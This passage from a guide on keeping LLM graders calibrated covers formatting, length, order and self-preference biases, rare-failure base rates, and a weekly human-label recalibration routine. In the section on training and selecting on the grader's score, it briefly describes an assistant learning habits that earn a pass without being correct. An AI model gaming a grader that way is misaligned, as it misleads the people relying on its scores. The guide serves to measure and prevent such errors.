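This happened even though Gemma agreed well with physicians. Its macro F1 with them was 0.698, compared with 0.672 between physicians. However, the physicians had labelled only the consensus criteria, so the comparison did not cover the specific criteria, on which Gemma was lenient.

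Changing the grader can also change which system wins. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues compared a medically trained version of the model EuroLLM-9B with the original, the trained version won 34% of comparisons when judged by one grader, 51% by another and 71% by a third.

### A new rubric, new replies or new labellers

Adding a criterion can change the grader's verdicts on the old ones. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, give the example of a chatbot response that encouraged a parent to give melatonin to a 10-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that the response broke a rule against regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked a larger set containing the same rule. Such inconsistencies almost always made the grader more lenient, and they became more common in every model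 as the set of rules grew.

When the shop added its fourth criterion, "right purchase", people therefore had to label only that criterion, as long as the wording of the others stayed the same. But the shop had to recheck the grader on all four. Even a rewording that keeps the meaning requires another check, particularly with a cheap grader. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that weaker models were highly sensitive to variations in the prompt.

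A grader's error rates can differ between two versions of one assistant for the same reasons they can differ between two assistants. They can also change when the assistant stays the same. If the grader catches wrong dates well but often misses omitted exclusions, its specificity will fall during a clearance sale, because more customers will ask about sale items that the shop does not refund.

New labellers may disagree with the old ones, just as the crowdworkers and experts disagreed when they rated the same news summaries. To check, the team can have the new labellers grade 50 old replies, including plenty of wrong and borderline ones. If they disagree with the old labels more often than the old labellers disagreed with one another, the team should resolve the difference before combining the two sets of labels.

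### Errors that follow irrelevant features

Some changes matter because the grader responds to features that aren't in the rubric. Suppose 20 of the shop's 40 wrong replies use bold text and bullet points and the other 20 are plain. The grader passes 16 of the formatted replies and 4 of the plain ones. Its specificity is 0.50 overall, but 0.20 on formatted replies and 0.80 on plain ones. If the next version of the assistant formats every reply, the raw pass rate will rise from 86% to 92% with no increase in the number of correct replies.

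Researchers have found errors of this kind that follow the order in which a grader receives two outputs, their length, their formatting, and whether the grader and the graded model belong to the same family. To test for one, the shop can make two versions of the same material that differ only in that feature:

| Feature | The two versions |
|---|---|
| **Order** | The same two replies, presented in both orders |
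| **Length** | The same reply with and without sentences that repeat its content |
| **Formatting** | The same words as plain text and with headings, bullet points and bold |
| **Kinship** | The same reply reworded by a model from the grader's family and by one from another family |

A person only has to confirm that the edit did not change which verdict is correct, which is much quicker than labelling new replies. Suppose the shop tests 50 wrong replies. For 9 of them the grader passes only the formatted version, and for 1 it passes only the plain version. If formatting had no effect, random changes between runs should go in both directions about equally, and a split this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The shop should test correct replies too, because formatting may affect the grader only when a reply is wrong.

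*Judging the Judges* (Soumik) tested five graders, partly on controlled pairs like these. Formatting had by far the largest effect, with a measured bias of 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favour of formatted text. Order had an effect of 0.04 or less. Llama and two Gemini models preferred longer answers, by 0.24 to 0.44, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. Penalising length for every grader would therefore make some of them worse. These are older models, so a current grader needs its own test.

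The order in which two outputs are shown may have a small effect on average but a large one on some comparisons. *Judging the Judges* tested 15 graders in more than 150,000 evaluations and found that the effect varied by grader and task and depended strongly on the gap in quality between the two outputs. The test pairs should therefore differ in quality about as much as the outputs the shop compares in practice.

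Length is hard to separate from quality outside such controlled pairs. Medical training raised the HealthBench score of Apertus-70B, one of Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues' models, by 10.0 points, but its answers also grew from about 3,250 to 5,060 characters. A standard adjustment for length reduced the gain to 4.6 points. This adjustment may overcorrect, since a longer answer can meet more criteria by including more useful information.

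Kinship is the hardest to test with pairs, because rewording a reply can also make it clearer. A second method uses human labels to compare the grader's scores for related and unrelated models on outputs that people rated equally. *Play Favorites* (2025) used expert labels to separate self-preference from real quality in more than 5,000 outputs. It found that some graders, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave systematically higher scores to their own outputs and to those of related models. Using a better model may not solve this, since Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that a study of 20 models found as much self-preference in the more capable ones, and sometimes more.

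### Measuring error group by group

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (October 2026) measures these errors in ordinary comparisons instead of constructed pairs. For each pair of answers, its grader, Muse-Glimmer-30B, output its confidence that people would prefer the first. The researchers divided the comparisons into groups, such as those where one answer was longer, and checked whether the grader's confidence matched people's choices in each group.

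To do this, they sorted a group's comparisons by the grader's confidence and kept a running total of the differences between that confidence and the human choices. The error is the distance between the total's highest and lowest points, as a percentage of the number of comparisons. The table gives the error in the worst group before and after applying CaLLM, the correction they propose:

| Dataset | Comparisons | Order | Length | Model family |
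|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PKU** | 73,900 | 12.3 → 2.8 | 22.5 → 5.6 | – |
| **ArenaExpl** | 53,800 | 16.1 → 3.7 | 16.2 → 4.5 | 16.1 → 2.6 |
| **PPE** | 10,200 | 15.0 → 5.4 | 16.1 → 7.5 | 15.0 → 4.8 |
| **RewardBench** | 3,000 | 7.4 → 6.9 | 13.1 → 5.2 | 6.8 → 5.2 |
| **MT-Bench** | 709 | 15.9 → 13.4 | 16.2 → 13.5 | 12.0 → 11.9 |

The uncorrected figures measure more than bias. On ArenaExpl all three are almost identical, which suggests that most of the error there was general overconfidence. A single correction for the whole dataset can reduce overconfidence, but CaLLM had a lower error than each of two such corrections in all 14 combinations of dataset and feature. This is better evidence than the uncorrected figures that the grader's errors differed between groups.

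CaLLM learns from human labels how the grader's errors vary with its confidence and with a numerical summary of how the two answers differ. Users don't have to specify which features to look for, although explicitly adding order, length and family lowered the error further. On the three largest datasets, CaLLM cut the remaining length error by 43 to 49%. It improved individual verdicts as well as confidence, raising the grader's accuracy by about 4.6 percentage points on average.

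The method needs a lot of labels. It achieved little on MT-Bench, which has 709 comparisons, and its guarantees are weaker for rare groups. It also cannot show that a feature caused the errors. For example, if long answers in a dataset tend to cover harder questions, the grader may be reacting to the difficulty rather than the length. With 200 labels, the shop would learn more from paired tests, because if it split its 40 wrong replies into 20 long and 20 short ones, a specificity of 0.50 in either group would have an interval of 0.30 to 0.70.

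### When failures are rare

When failures are rare, most of a grader's flags can be wrong even if its error rates are low. Suppose 0.1% of outputs fail, and the grader catches 95% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good outputs. Of 100,000 outputs, 100 are failures, and the grader catches 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 good outputs, so only 95 of its 5,090 flags, or about 2%, are correct.

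Catching every failure would barely change this figure. Reducing the share of good outputs that the grader flags from 5% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

MagicSchool faced this problem with graders that looked for faults such as harmful content, excessive praise and mathematical errors. When a second model reviewed 140,000 flags from six months of grading, it did not confirm 94% of them. Rohlfs and colleagues then revised 21 of the graders in three ways:

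- **Repeated runs.** The grader reads an output up to five times, and the output fails only if every run fails it. The process stops at the first pass, which keeps the cost low.
- **Choice of grader.** The team chose a model for each fault. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on many questions of tone and teaching, and GPT-5.4 on structure and mathematics.
- **Softer rubrics.** Many graders now fail an output only if the fault is unambiguous, or if it dominates the whole response. The old rubric for excessive praise could fail a response for three praising phrases close together, even if it also gave specific corrections.

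On 2,482 synthetic test cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88, and the share that were correct rose from 0.6% to 48.9%. Rohlfs and colleagues did not test the three changes separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed. They also tuned the graders on the same 2,482 cases, and they checked the old flags partly with fixed rules but the new ones entirely by hand. The number of correct flags rose from 24 to 43, so either the old graders had missed real failures or the check of the old flags had wrongly dismissed some.

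Softer rubrics also change what counts as a failure. The grader for shallow responses used to flag 54.7% of cases and now flags 0.12%. Some of the old flags were surely mistakes, but a response that is shallow in only one part may now pass because the team decided such cases don't matter. That is a reasonable decision for a team with little time to read flags, but scores from before and after the change measure different things.

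Counting an output as a failure only if every run fails it removes false flags that appear in only some runs, but it also misses real failures that the grader catches inconsistently. If the grader catches a failure in 70% of runs, and the runs are independent, all five runs in a set of five will catch it only 17% of the time.

The team tested the new graders on 570 severe cases to check that they still caught serious failures, and the graders caught all 570. But these cases were synthetic, and the team had removed the borderline ones. Blatant failures are the most likely to fail in every run, so this test could not measure how many subtler failures the new graders miss. Some graders were tested on only 12 severe cases, and catching all 12 is consistent with a true catch rate as low as 73.5%.

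Random sampling cannot easily fill this gap. At a failure rate of 0.1%, people would have to read about 40,000 outputs to find 40 failures. If they read 600 outputs that the grader had passed and found no failures, the failure rate among passed outputs could still be as high as 0.6%, six times the overall rate. A developer can measure how many of the grader's flags are right by having people read the flagged outputs, but may have to use constructed cases to test what the grader misses. The developer should report that these cases are constructed.

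### Training and selecting on the grader's score

A calibration can also stop holding because the developer uses the grader to improve the system. Suppose the shop's assistant now writes drafts until the grader passes one, then sends that draft to the customer. The raw pass rate of the replies it sends is 100%, but if the drafts resemble the 200 labelled replies, only 88% of those that pass are correct.

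The old error rates no longer apply to these replies. The grader passed every wrong reply that reaches customers, so its specificity on the replies they receive is zero. Correcting the score with the old specificity of 0.50 gives an estimate above 100%. The selection helped customers, raising the share of correct replies from 80% to 88%, but the score rose by 14 points, more than the actual 8-point improvement.

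Training on the grader's score can have the same effect more gradually. Any habit that earns a pass becomes more common, whether or not it makes the reply more correct. If the grader accepts "about a month", the assistant may learn to write it everywhere. People therefore have to label the newest outputs, produced after the training or selection. The shop should also keep some labelled replies out of the training data.

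Netflix uses a similar loop for the short explanations that accompany its recommendations, according to FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a Japanese account of a post on the company's technology blog. One model writes an explanation, and a grader passes or fails it and gives a reason, which the first model can use to rewrite it. In one experiment, the system produced hundreds of thousands of explanations a week. People regrade about 300 a week, and Netflix recalibrates the grader if its verdicts have drifted from theirs. FORSMILE notes that Netflix has not published figures for the results.

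### A recalibration routine

The shop can watch for most of these changes with a few hours' work a month. It should record the exact version of its grader and avoid automatic upgrades if the provider allows this. Each week it reruns the grader on the 200 labelled replies, and people label 50 new replies, drawn at random, without seeing the grader's verdicts. At two minutes a reply, the labelling takes less than two hours a week. After four weeks, the new labels form a calibration set as large as the original.

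The weekly labels are necessary because the raw pass rate can stay at 86% while quality falls, if the assistant's new errors are more plausible and the grader misses more of them.

The shop should do more than its weekly checks if any of these things happens:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| **The grader, its prompt or its settings change** | Count its errors on the labelled replies before using its new scores |
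| **More verdicts on the 200 labelled replies change than in a normal week** | Ask the provider whether the model has changed |
| **The raw pass rate moves by more than 4 points in a week** | Look for the cause, since chance alone would do this about once in a hundred weeks |
| **People pass fewer than 74% or more than 86% of the latest 200 replies** | Recalculate the grader's error rates from the latest labels |
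| **The assistant, the refund policy or the range of customers changes** | Revise the rubric if necessary, and label a new random sample |
| **A customer reports a wrong reply that the grader passed** | Look for similar replies, and check whether the rubric covers the fault |

When a score changes and nobody knows why, the shop should check the grader first, because that takes the least work. If the grader's verdicts on the 200 labelled replies have changed, the grader is at least part of the cause. If they have not, labellers can regrade some old replies to show whether their standard has shifted. If their standard has not shifted either, the new replies probably differ from the old ones.

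*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes similar advice that Google published in October. Google recommends running a grader repeatedly on the same outputs, measuring its agreement with experts using a statistic that corrects for chance, and using several graders. It suggests that differences between at least two models can reveal deteriorating evaluations without immediate human review. This is a useful extra check for changes in one grader, but two models can make the same error, so the shop still needs its weekly human labels.

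If the grader has become worse, developers can revise its prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a loop in which developers run the grader on expert-labelled items, measure agreement, study the mismatches, change the prompt and repeat. The final check still needs labels that weren't used in these revisions. At Netflix, a person has to approve any change to the rubric, and the team can quickly restore the previous version.

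Finally, the shop has to connect its new scores with its old ones. If it has kept the old replies, it can regrade them with the new grader and use human labels from each period to correct both sets of scores. Otherwise, it should mark the change on its chart and start a new line.
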